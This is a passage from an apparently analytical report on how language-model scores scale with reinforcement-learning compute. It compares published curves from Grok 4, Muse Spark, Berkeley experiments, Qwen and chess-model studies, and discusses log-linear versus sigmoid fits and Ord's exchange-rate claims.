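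Another is that the final training run is a small part of a developer's research spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Suppose a company spends 9.6% of its research compute budget on final runs, split equally between pretraining and RL. Using ten times more RL would multiply its spending on final runs by 5.5 but raise its total spending on research compute by only 43%. The next tenfold increase would multiply that new total by four. On this accounting, costs start to rise steeply about one order of magnitude of RL compute later than Ord's comparison with pretraining implies. The calculation probably understates the increases, because it holds spending on experiments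 fixed, and a company preparing a much larger RL run would probably want larger trial runs as well.

At the launch, an xAI speaker also described a data bottleneck, in which hard problems with reliably checkable answers grow scarcer as the model improves. This scarcity may also explain the ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments. A company that multiplied its RL compute by ten without finding new problems could end up paying 5.5 times as much for very little improvement.

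### RL budgets after Grok 4

xAI promised in the same post to continue scaling RL "to unprecedented levels" and to extend it from problems with checkable answers to complex real-world ones. Later evidence from other companies shows RL taking a larger share of training, but says little about the return beyond equality.

The chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all use the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and RL compute alone drove 18 months of improvement. If so, RL improved OpenAI's models a great deal without a new pretrained model. But OpenAI hasn't published its RL budgets, and post-training includes changes in data and method as well as compute.

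Epoch AI suggests that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because a larger run would have taken more time than competition allowed. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training budgets once the company had worked out how to scale post-training productively. On this view, a lack of time and know-how held OpenAI back in 2025, and it had not yet reached the cost barrier that Ord describes.

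The same RL budget can also be a small share of one model's pretraining compute and a large share of another's. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's pretraining at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. By the lowest estimate in the earlier table, Grok 4's RL took about 6.4 × 10^25, which is 14% of the compute xAI used for pretraining but would be about 170% of GPT-4o's. Exceeding pretraining compute with RL is therefore not much of an achievement for a company with a small base model, because it takes relatively little compute.

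The clearest claim of RL compute exceeding pretraining compute concerns Composer 1.5, a model from the programming-software company Cursor. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor produced it by increasing RL 20x on an unchanged base model, and spent more compute on RL than had gone into pretraining that base. The article cites this as a sign that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute at the leading laboratories, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one programming model.

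A twentyfold increase in RL compute on a fixed base model is a better experiment than the change from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Scores for both versions on one benchmark would give a slope over 1.3 orders of magnitude, mostly in the range where RL used less compute than pretraining. If RL compute finished just above pretraining compute, it started at about 5% of it, and the increase slightly less than doubled the total. Grok 4's tenfold increase also ended with the two near equality. Another increase of the same size from that point would multiply total compute by much more.

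## Straight lines or bending curves: Muse Spark and a Berkeley test

In 2026 Meta and Microsoft published curves showing how a model's scores change during RL training. Both companies describe the curves as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points, but the ScaleRL curve bends towards a ceiling. The two shapes can be almost impossible to tell apart over the range of compute a developer has already used, yet they imply very different gains from RL compute beyond that range.

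### Muse Spark's plots

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced the first model from the company's Superintelligence Labs and presented two plots of its RL training. In the first, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) and pass@16 (the share solved at least once in 16 attempts) on the training problems both rise log-linearly with the number of training steps. The second shows accuracy rising on held-out tasks.

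Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of approaches it tries. This reading has some support. If every problem were equally hard, raising pass@1 from 5% to 10% would raise pass@16 from 56% to 81%, and a further rise to 15% would bring pass@16 only to 93%. Both scores can rise in straight lines only if the problems vary in difficulty and the model keeps making progress on the hard ones. But 16 attempts is a modest number, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, RL often raised pass@1 while lowering the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

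The straight lines are also for problems the model trained on, where scores can improve partly because it has seen the same problems before. The held-out plot is better evidence of general improvement, but Meta calls that improvement smooth and predictable and does not call it log-linear. Meta's text gives no step counts or scores and does not name the held-out set, so there is no figure for the gain per tenfold increase to compare with o1's. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports that Muse Spark is a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the training either.

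Microsoft AI (2026) makes a similar claim in its report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model not trained to imitate another model's answers. It says it optimised its RL set-up for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Its curves show scores on outside benchmarks, the 2025 AIME and a hard subset of recent LiveCodeBench programming problems. If the team chose its methods for producing a steady climb, however, a straight line partly reflects that choice and may be weak evidence of how RL behaves under other recipes.

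### Converting steps into compute

Both companies describe training progress in steps, but a step uses more compute when the model writes longer answers. If the compute per step is proportional to answer length, the slope against the logarithm of compute equals the slope against the logarithm of steps, multiplied by the average answer length so far and divided by the current length. For example, if answers have averaged 10,000 tokens, the slope against compute is two-thirds of the slope against steps when current answers run to 15,000 tokens, and twice the slope against steps when they run to 5,000.

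Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalised long reasoning, because it expects to serve the model to billions of users. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens. After that, its answers lengthened again and its scores rose further. A straight line plotted against training steps would therefore overstate the returns to compute in the first phase, and probably understate them during at least part of the second.

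Ord claims that most of the benefit of RL comes through longer answers. The compression phase suggests that a model can keep much of what it gained from long reasoning while using fewer tokens, which would lower the cost of each answer. But the final improvement came with longer answers again, and without token counts we can't tell whether the finished model reasons for longer than before the compression.

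In the Berkeley experiments, Cheng and colleagues fitted the same training runs against both steps and GPU-hours, which allows an estimate of how much the choice of unit matters. On AIME 2024, the slope against steps was about 1.4 times the slope against GPU-hours, because answers grew longer. Ten times as many steps therefore took about 25 times as many GPU-hours. Answer length grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of steps, in the terms that the commenter Jacob used when discussing Ord's essay. Longer answers reduced the slope by a little under a third, compared with a half in the simple case that he and Ord considered.

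### Two training runs and two formulas

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the straight line and the sigmoid directly. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, in two runs. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems. The other added 5,000 programming problems, for which the reward was the share of ten tests that the code passed.

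They fitted both formulas to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total compute, and compared the new scores with the forecasts. They used five benchmarks: MATH500, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, LiveCodeBench, and ACPBench, which tests reasoning about plans and actions. None of these benchmarks consists of problems held out from the training set, so this was a harder test of forecasting than the one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

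The runs were small. Based on the fitted lines, the mathematics run had used roughly 4,000 GPU-hours at step 200 and the mixed run roughly 5,000. Both started at 14.3% on AIME 2024, and the mathematics run rose to 33.1% and the mixed run to 46.2%. The fitted slopes convert to 13 points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours for the mathematics run and 22 for the mixed run, compared with 16.5 on o1's RL curve. In log-odds, counting from where each fitted line crosses the starting score, the slopes are about 0.75 and 1.1, compared with 0.69 for o1.

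The mathematics slope was nearly 70% steeper when programming problems were added, about a tenth as many as the mathematics problems. Each mix was run only once, so some of the difference could be chance, but it is another sign that the slope depends on the training data.

Up to step 200, the two formulas fit about equally well. Cheng and colleagues report an R² above 0.99 on average (1 is a perfect fit), but their table of fits to single benchmarks has values from 0.845 to 0.987. The higher figure presumably describes the fit to the average score across benchmarks, which is smoother than most of the individual curves.

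### What happened after step 200

Beyond the fitted range, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely than the sigmoid. The mixed run's later scores on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench were closer to the sigmoid and fell further and further below the straight line. Forecasts were less reliable on programming and planning than on mathematics, where training scores were less noisy.

The next table shows how far apart the forecasts were on AIME 2024. The figures are calculated from the paper's fits against training steps. Its fits against GPU-hours gave the same overall pattern.

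| Step | Mathematics run: sigmoid | Mathematics run: line | Mixed run: sigmoid | Mixed run: line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.5% | 28.4% | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| 200 (end of the fit) | 33.7% | 33.8% | 44.7% | 47.3% |
| 350 (end of the test) | 36.0% | 38.2% | 45.5% | 54.9% |
| 2,000 (beyond the data) | 37.8% | 51.9% | 45.8% | 78.5% |

The forecasts for step 350 differ by more than nine points in the mixed run, enough to tell them apart clearly, but by only about two points in the mathematics run. The team scored AIME on 32 answers to each of 30 problems, which leaves a random sampling error of up to about 1.6 points. The mathematics run came closer to the line, but the forecasts are so close together that this is weak evidence that its returns were holding up. The bend in the mixed run is much better evidence of diminishing returns.

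Both results cover only a doubling of compute (0.3 orders of magnitude), while Ord's argument concerns increases of two to six orders of magnitude. The two forecasts for the mathematics run would be 14 points apart by step 2,000, and a run of that length would settle which was better.

### A theory that allows both shapes

Cheng and colleagues also suggest why such simple formulas fit RL. They treat each response as having two stages. The language model first selects a strategy from a fixed library, such as simplifying an expression or searching through every case, and then carries it out. Rewarding correct answers makes the model more likely to select the strategies that produce them.

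To derive a curve, the team considers one training problem and a late stage of training in which the model no longer gets better at carrying out strategies and only changes which one it chooses. Let p be the probability that it chooses a valid strategy. If the penalty for drifting from the original model is very weak, p increases at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]².

Progress is slow when p is low, because there are few successes to reinforce, and when p is high, because few failures remain. By this equation, raising p from 1% to 10% takes about 3.6 times as much training as raising it from 10% to 90%, and so does raising it from 90% to 99%. Training on one problem also raises scores on other problems, to the extent that the model represents them as similar to the training problem.

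This produces an S-shaped curve that is close to both formulas over a limited stretch, though neither is always the better approximation. The team proves upper bounds on the error of each. For a short enough stretch, the bounds shrink with the square of the change in p. In the main text, the bounds are below 1% for stretches of up to 30 percentage points, but in an appendix example where p rises from 65% to 95%, they are 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the straight line.

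The theory therefore gives a reason to trust either formula within the range of the data, but no reason to prefer one beyond it. It also measures compute as elapsed training time, so it leaves out the extra compute needed as answers get longer. In the theory, the ceiling is the score the model would reach if it always chose strategies that training favours. Learning a new strategy or getting better at an old one would raise that ceiling, but the derivation excludes both.

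### Why a straight stretch hides the ceiling

The resemblance between the shapes follows from the sigmoid itself. Near the midpoint of the curve, the formula is approximately

R_C ≈ (R_0 + A) / 2 + (A − R_0) × (B / 4) × ln(C / C_mid).

This is a straight line in the logarithm of compute. It approximates the curve unusually well because the next term in the expansion, the squared logarithm, is zero at the midpoint. At either end of the tenfold range of compute centered on the midpoint, the line is off by about 3% of the total gain with an exponent of 1 and about 0.1% with an exponent of 0.3.

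The slope of this line depends on the product of the exponent B and the total gain, A − R_0. A straight stretch is enough to estimate that product but not the two factors separately, because a small B with a large total gain can produce the same slope as a large B with a small one.

The o1 chart shows how much this matters. The curves in the next table all pass through Ord's two end points, 33% and 66%, which are separated by a factor of 100 in RL compute.

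| Curve through o1's end points | Exponent B | Largest gap from a straight line | After 10x more compute | After 100x more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | – | 0 | 82.5% | 99% |
| Sigmoid from 0% to 100% | 0.30 | 0.3 points | 79% | 88% |
| Sigmoid from 20% to 80% | 0.54 | 0.9 points | 75% | 79% |
| Sigmoid from 30% to 70% | 1.02 | 2.9 points | 70% | 70% |

Between the two end points, the first two sigmoids stay within one percentage point of the straight line. Nobody could tell them apart by eye from a few dots on a chart of a fifteen-problem exam, and even the third would be hard to rule out. Yet after another 100x increase in compute, the curves range from 70% to 99%. The joined o1 and o3 chart reaches 88%, which is evidence against the lower ceilings for OpenAI's training programme as a whole. It does not show where o1's own recipe would have levelled off.

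If o1's ceiling was close to 70%, even Ord's 10,000-fold increase in RL compute would not have taken the model to 80% with that recipe. The straight lines from Meta and Microsoft show that returns had not collapsed within the plotted range, but not how much further scores can rise.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, met the same problem when they trained small language models to solve chess puzzles. They show that the slope at any point on the sigmoid is proportional to the product of the exponent, the share of the gain already made and the gain still to come. A shallow slope can therefore mean that a run has barely started or is nearly finished. Most of their runs were too short to determine a ceiling, so they fitted straight lines instead. They estimate that finding the ceilings of their larger models would take roughly ten times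 more RL compute per run.

### How firmly the data fix a ceiling

Researchers can still fit a sigmoid to a short run and get a ceiling, but the Berkeley fits show that some of these ceilings mean little. The next table compares ceilings fitted to the same scores, first against GPU-hours and then against steps.

| Run and benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling fitted to GPU-hours | Ceiling fitted to steps |
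|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics run, AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Mixed run, AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics run, MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics run, LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed run, LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

The 100% values are artefacts of the fitting procedure, because the team did not allow ceilings above 100% and the best fit in these cases reached that limit. On LiveCodeBench, the mathematics run had gained only six points in 200 steps, so its early scores gave almost no indication of where it would level off. For the mixed run, the ceiling on the same benchmark moved by more than ten points when the team changed only the unit of compute. Cheng and colleagues caution that the fitted values do not establish long-run limits.

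Estimates of the ceiling are more reliable once the curve has bent. It had already bent for the mixed run on AIME 2024, where the two fits differ by less than a point. The same was true of the largest ScaleRL run, which had made 93% of its fitted gain by the end of the fitting range. The forecast is therefore most reliable after the developer has paid for the training that produces most of the gain, which limits its value.

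Even a well-determined ceiling applies only to the training method it was fitted to. When the Berkeley team trained the same base model to imitate worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, the resulting model scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, about 17 points above the ceiling fitted to the mixed RL run.

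## How the pretrained model changes the return to RL compute

A slope or ceiling fitted to a training run also depends on the starting model. Ord's charts follow o1 and o3, and most ScaleRL runs used a single 8-billion-parameter model, so neither shows what the same RL would do for a much weaker or stronger model. Other researchers have trained sets of models to find out. Their results affect the pessimistic reading's fixed exchange rate between RL and inference, and its estimate that RL would need 1,000,000x more compute to match one GPT-level jump.

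### Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 63 models with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They started from open Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes and repeated each configuration three times. They limited answers to 4,096 tokens, less than a third of the standard ScaleRL limit, so the models had little room to improve by reasoning for longer.

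The team measured test loss L, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong, or 1 minus its pass rate. They fitted this formula:

log L = −k(N) log X + E(N)

N is the number of parameters and X is either compute or the amount of training data. E(N) sets the height of the line and k(N) its steepness. The steepness rises with model size but levels off:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0 / N)

K_max is the steepness that an infinitely large model would have, and N_0 is the size at which a model reaches half that steepness. For base models and compute, the fitted K_max is 0.135 and the fitted N_0 is 13.1 billion parameters.

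Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−k). At k = 0.1 the loss falls by about 21%, so a model that failed half the problems would fail about 40%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/k) times as much compute, which is about 1,000 times as much at k = 0.1.

To test the formula, the team fitted it to the models up to 32 billion parameters, predicted the steepness for the 72-billion-parameter model, and reported close agreement. The smaller base models give K_max = 0.152 and N_0 = 17.4 billion, so the predicted k for the largest model is 0.122. The team's other fit, based on the early part of each model's training, gives 0.114. For the instruction-tuned models, both fits give 0.103. The formula predicts the steepness well, but it has no rule for E(N), so it can't by itself predict the score of a model size that hasn't been trained.

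One experiment held the total amount of training fixed and drew it from smaller and smaller sets of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times caused no significant loss of performance, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. A shortage of problems therefore limits longer runs less than it might seem, provided the problems are still hard enough to learn from. The gains from training were mostly in mathematics. Scores on programming and science barely moved, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

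### How much of the rise comes from the unit

The fitted k rises more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Part of this rise comes from measuring failures, which weakens it as evidence that better models get more out of RL. The next table converts the fitted slopes into the report's usual units, assuming that each model's last tenfold increase in compute followed its fitted line and ended at the final pass rate the team reports.

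| Base model | k | Fall in loss per tenfold | Final pass rate | Points in the last tenfold | Log-odds in the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.005 | 1% | 7.0% | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 3B | 0.025 | 6% | 18.2% | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| 7B | 0.047 | 10% | 33.8% | 7.6 | 0.36 |
| 14B | 0.070 | 15% | 45.0% | 9.6 | 0.40 |
| 32B | 0.096 | 20% | 54.0% | 11.4 | 0.46 |
| 72B | 0.114 | 23% | 60.7% | 11.8 | 0.48 |

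Between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, k increases 4.5-fold but the gain in log-odds increases by only about 30%. They differ because the same gain in log-odds removes a smaller share of failures when a model fails nearly every problem. Doubling the odds of success raises a 5% pass rate to just under 10%, which removes only a twentieth of the failures, but it removes a third of them for a model that starts at 50%. For a model with pass rate p, the gain in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute is roughly 2.3 × k / p. If RL improved every model's log-odds at the same rate, k would still rise with model size, because larger models have higher pass rates, and then level off, because pass rates can't exceed 100%.

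The 0.5-billion-parameter model learns more slowly in either unit. Above 3 billion parameters, the remaining differences in log-odds are too small to support a strong conclusion.

These slopes are also less favourable than o1's. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 0.48 in log-odds, compared with 0.69 on Ord's reading of o1's RL curve. Raising the pass rate from 20% to 80% cuts the loss to a quarter, which would take about 190,000x more compute at k = 0.114 and 29,000x at K_max. Ord's figure for o1 was 10,000x. The short answer limit and the choice of GRPO may explain some of the gap. These figures also come from extending the lines far beyond the data.

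The straight line may not hold that far in any case. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit the same experiments with an S-curve that has a separate floor for each model size. They estimate that RL can reduce the loss by at most 7 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 19 for 7 billion, 25 for 14 billion, 33 for 32 billion and 31 for 72 billion. If these estimates are right, the largest model had no more to gain from RL than the next largest. However, the team used only the first 30% of training for the fits and considers several parts of the formula underdetermined.

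The review *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) presents the ScaleRL formula alongside Tan's and treats the pair as "a reading device rather than a universal law". That caution is warranted here because Tan's main formula has no ceiling. If a larger model has a higher ceiling but approaches it no faster, the difference can appear in Tan's formula only as a larger k. ScaleRL's larger-model run fits this case, with a higher ceiling and nearly the same exponent.

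### Chess models with controlled pretraining

Pretrained models differ in how much text they were trained on as well as in size. Shen and colleagues also varied that amount, which was practical because they used chess instead of ordinary language. Their models learned to predict the next token in records of human games on the website Lichess, written in a vocabulary of 81 tokens.

After pretraining, the team used the same 33,000 puzzles to teach every model to write out possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. They then applied GRPO, sampling eight attempts per puzzle and rewarding an attempt only if every move was right. The main analysis covers 36 RL runs on models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, with each size pretrained on several amounts of data.

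The team fitted straight lines to these runs, most of which were too short to show where performance would level off, and used only two middle bands of puzzle difficulty. Including the easiest puzzles would have made strong pretraining look harmful to RL, because the 200- and 680-million-parameter models quickly approached their limits on them and had low slopes.

The resulting law combines a starting level with a slope:

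R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the pass rate after RL, C is RL compute in arithmetic operations, and C_ref is a reference amount, set at 10^20. N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. L_pt is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. The two functions are

f(L_pt) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L_pt)

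g(N, T) = α + β log₁₀ T + γ log₁₀ N

The value of g is the gain from ten times more RL compute. When the team refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, the data coefficient β ranged from 0.016 to 0.019 and the parameter coefficient γ from 0.004 to 0.014. Ten times more pretraining data therefore raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 points, more than the 0.4 to 1.4 points from ten times more parameters.

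The 20-million-parameter runs came close enough to levelling off for the team to estimate their ceilings. Across ten runs that differed only in pretraining, the estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and rose as pretraining loss fell. Better pretraining thus raised both the speed of improvement and its estimated ceiling.

The team found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained mainly on mathematical text. They gave the same later training to 14 versions of the model, which had been pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. The versions with more pretraining improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. This makes the chess result less likely to be specific to chess, though the extra pretraining was largely on mathematics, the same subject that the RL trained.

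### The same increase on a weaker and a stronger base

To see the size of the effect, suppose one chess model has a pretraining loss of 0.60 and another has a loss of 0.50. The team's fit implies that no amount of pretraining would bring the loss below 0.412, so the second model has less than half as much avoidable loss as the first. The team also fitted f at smaller amounts of RL compute, so the law gives each model's score at several budgets.

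| Pretraining loss | Pass rate at 10^18 | At 10^19 | At 10^20 | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 16.6% | 20.4% | 24.2% | 3.8 | 0.23 |

The same tenfold increase in RL compute adds twice as many percentage points on the stronger base model as on the weaker one. The gains are nearly equal in log-odds, with the weaker model's slightly larger. The chess models therefore behave much like Qwen models above 3 billion parameters. RL multiplies the odds of success by about the same factor whatever the base model, and the number of percentage points this adds depends on the base model.

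The gains from pretraining and RL therefore multiply, at least in part. Starting from the weaker model at 10^18 operations, 100x more RL compute alone adds 3.6 points, and better pretraining alone adds 11.3. Doing both adds 18.8 points, about 4 more than the sum of the separate gains. This extra gain should shrink once pass rates are well above 50%, which fits the low slopes on the easiest puzzles.

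### What happens to Ord's exchange rates

If RL adds 1.8 points per tenfold increase in compute on one model and 3.8 on another, a single exchange rate between RL and inference can hold for both only if the return to inference also doubles. Neither study measured the return to inference, but it may well double, because longer reasoning, like RL, might multiply the odds of a correct answer by a similar factor on every model. Ord's two-to-one ratio could then hold as a ratio of log-odds slopes, even though the points gained from each kind of compute would vary widely between models. These results are therefore a reason not to apply o1's 16.5 points per tenfold to other models, but they do not refute Ord's ratio.

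The chess results allow a more direct comparison with Ord's exchange rate between RL and pretraining. By the team's pretraining formula, cutting the loss from 0.60 to 0.50 takes roughly 20x more compute if the developer divides it well between model size and data. To get the same improvement through RL, the weaker model would have to rise from 9.0% to 24.2%. That would take more than eight further orders of magnitude of RL compute if each order kept adding the same number of percentage points, or more than four if each kept adding the same amount in log-odds. Each order of magnitude of pretraining compute is then worth between three and six orders of RL compute, compared with three in Ord's estimate for a GPT-level jump.

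This supports his jump claim only crudely, because it extends the RL lines well past the data and ignores their ceilings. Pretraining is also unusually effective in chess, where the loss falls much faster with added data than it does in language. A language model would probably need more than 20x the compute for a similar improvement, which would make RL look better by comparison.

The same law still favors spending some compute on RL, because the first few orders of magnitude take little compute and raise the score more when the base model is strong. When Shen and colleagues used their law to find the best division of a fixed budget, RL's share rose with the total, from about 20% at budgets where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was. The measured runs showed the same trend, with RL's share rising from 5% to 32% along the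 best-performing runs of the 20-million-parameter model. These shares apply to solving a puzzle in one attempt. For solving it at least once in 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

The shares also count arithmetic operations, not machine time. If RL performs a fifth as many operations per hour as pretraining, as Grok 4's prices suggest, 28% of operations would take about two-thirds of machine time. A developer paying by the hour would choose less RL than that. Still, a developer whose RL takes as much machine time as pretraining, as xAI apparently claimed for Grok 4, is not necessarily overspending.

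### A model in which RL's share falls again

In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about large budgets. They analyse an artificial learner simple enough to describe with equations. Pretraining finds the informative features of the data, and later stages train a single-layer network to make decisions from them. The learner gets feedback on every decision during imitation, but during RL it gets a reward only when all the decisions in a sequence are right.

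RL starts slowly on a weak model because the model rarely gets every decision in a sequence right. If each decision is right with probability P, a sequence of T decisions earns a reward with probability P^T. For six decisions, that is about 5% when P is 0.6 and 53% when P is 0.9. Imitation before RL shortens the slow start, and the team saw the same effect when training a 1-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics. In the artificial learner, better pretraining also raised the share of later training that should go to RL, which agrees with the chess results.

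However, RL's best share of the whole budget first rose and then fell as the budget grew. More imitation raised the level that RL could eventually reach, so beyond some point it was better to give imitation a larger share. Shen and colleagues could not have observed this, because they gave every model the same amount of imitation and divided only the remainder between pretraining and RL. The artificial learner has an unlimited supply of worked examples, with a fixed fraction of wrong labels, and needs only the compute to train on them. A company that can produce good examples cheaply with an existing model is closer to that case than one that needs experts to write them.

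Patel and colleagues also find that the lowest error RL can reach is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so quadrupling the data halves that error. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable in their model because RL cannot change the features learned in pretraining, whereas real RL runs usually update the whole network.

### When stronger pretraining stops helping RL

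Some experiments suggest that the return to RL has a threshold instead of rising steadily as the pretrained model improves. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL worked on a 1-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, as tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, though, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that when only complete success earned a reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model struggled to improve early in training, while a 7-billion-parameter model learned quickly. The larger model also levelled off higher. An average slope across such runs would mix models that learn at different rates with models that have hardly begun to learn.

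RL can also have little to add when pretraining already covers the problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. Pretraining covered problems of 2 to 10 operations. On these problems, RL raised the share solved in one attempt but not the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. When the researchers applied RL to problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, the models solved a larger share of problems of 11 to 20 operations at least once in 128 attempts.

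This is compatible with the finding that RL returns rise with pretraining. More pretraining steepened the RL curve on chess puzzles that the models still usually failed, whereas Zhang and colleagues' result applies to problems that pretraining already covers. A developer who improves the base model therefore also has to find harder problems, or the added benefit from RL will disappear. Pretraining still has to include some examples of the problem type. When the team introduced a new type of story problem, RL failed to teach it if that type made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but succeeded at 1%.

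Making models even larger may increase the slope only slightly. In Tan's main fit for base models, k for an infinitely large model would be only 18% higher than for the 72-billion-parameter model. The fit to the smaller models gives 24%. The slope in the chess law is also limited, even though the law has it rising with the logarithm of pretraining data, because pretraining loss has a floor. At that floor, the fitted values imply a gain of about 7 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, less than twice the stronger model's gain in the example. In log-odds, the gain is about 0.31, hardly more than for the weaker models.

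How well either pattern holds for the largest commercial models is unknown. Tan and colleagues found that their formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, but they tested only models that use all their parameters for every token, unlike many recent large models, including DeepSeek's. The chess law covers an even narrower range. When Shen and colleagues fitted it without the 680-million-parameter runs and used it to predict them, the typical error was 4.8 points, more than the stronger model in the example gains from a tenfold increase in RL compute. Their RL budgets reached about 10^20 operations, nearly six orders of magnitude below the lowest estimate for Grok 4.

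## The curves compared, and how much longer or repeated answers explain

The next table compares the main published curves. The first two rows are based on Ord's readings of OpenAI's charts, and most of the other gains are converted from published scores or fitted values. An empty cell means there is no usable figure.

| Curve | Compute unit | Orders of magnitude | Test | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold | Limit on answer length | Does it bend? |
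|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Relative RL compute | 2 | AIME | 16.5 | 0.69 | | Not visibly |
| o1 and o3 joined | Relative compute, most likely RL | 4 | AIME, another edition | 15.5 | 0.76 | | Not visibly |
| ScaleRL, largest run | GPU-hours | 1.8 | Held-out Polaris problems | 18 to 33 | 0.75 to 1.4 | About 14,000 tokens | Yes |
| R1-Zero | Steps | 2 to 4 | AIME 2024 | 15.5 to 31 | 0.73 to 1.46 | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | |
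| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | Relative RL compute, as claimed | 1 | GPQA | 4 | 0.4 | | |
| Muse Spark | Steps | | Its own training problems | | | Penalty on length | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, mathematics run | GPU-hours | About 1.8 | AIME 2024 | 13 | 0.75 | 16,384 tokens | Not clearly |
| Cheng and colleagues, mixed run | GPU-hours | About 1.8 | AIME 2024 | 22 | 1.1 | 16,384 tokens | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues, 72B base model | Training compute | 1 (the last tenfold) | 500 held-out mathematics problems | 11.8 | 0.48 | 4,096 tokens | Uncertain |
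| Shen and colleagues, chess models | Arithmetic operations | 2 | Chess puzzles | 1.8 to 3.8 | 0.23 to 0.27 | | In the smallest models |

ScaleRL has a range because its starting score is unknown. The R1-Zero range depends on whether counting starts at step 1 or step 100, and the chess range covers a weaker and a stronger base model.

### Why the slopes do not form a ranking

The ScaleRL row shows results for one model on a fixed set of problems, and its gain is measured over the tenfold increase in compute where the curve is steepest. The joined o1 and o3 row and the Grok row compare successive models, which may also differ in data and training recipe.

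The choice of test matters at least as much. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run, the fitted gain per tenfold increase in GPU-hours is 13 points on AIME 2024, 10.5 on ACPBench, 9 on AIME 2025, 6 on MATH500 and 3 on LiveCodeBench (converted from their fits). All five figures come from the same model and training, so a fourfold difference between two rows of the table could come from the test alone. Scores on held-out problems from the training set show how well the model has learned that type of problem, while AIME scores also depend on how far the learning carries over.

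The unit of compute has a smaller but systematic effect. R1-Zero and Muse Spark have only steps, which flatters their returns whenever answers lengthen.

Most of the gains lie between 0.4 and 1.5 in log-odds, and o1's is toward the lower end of that range. Only o1's curve comes with an inference curve for the same model on the same test, so the other rows can't be used to test Ord's ratio between the two curves.

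### Ord's comparison at a fixed number of tokens

A training curve combines the gain from better reasoning at a given length with the gain from longer answers. Ord tried to separate the two gains in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the essay that is the source of the length claim.

He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the model he assumed it was built from, the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, which many users call Sonnet 3.6. Using benchmark data from Epoch AI, he plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and the points lay close to a straight line. The gap between that line and Sonnet 3.6's score, measured at the number of tokens Sonnet 3.6 used, is the improvement at equal length, which he calls the RL boost. The rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

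| Test | RL boost at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

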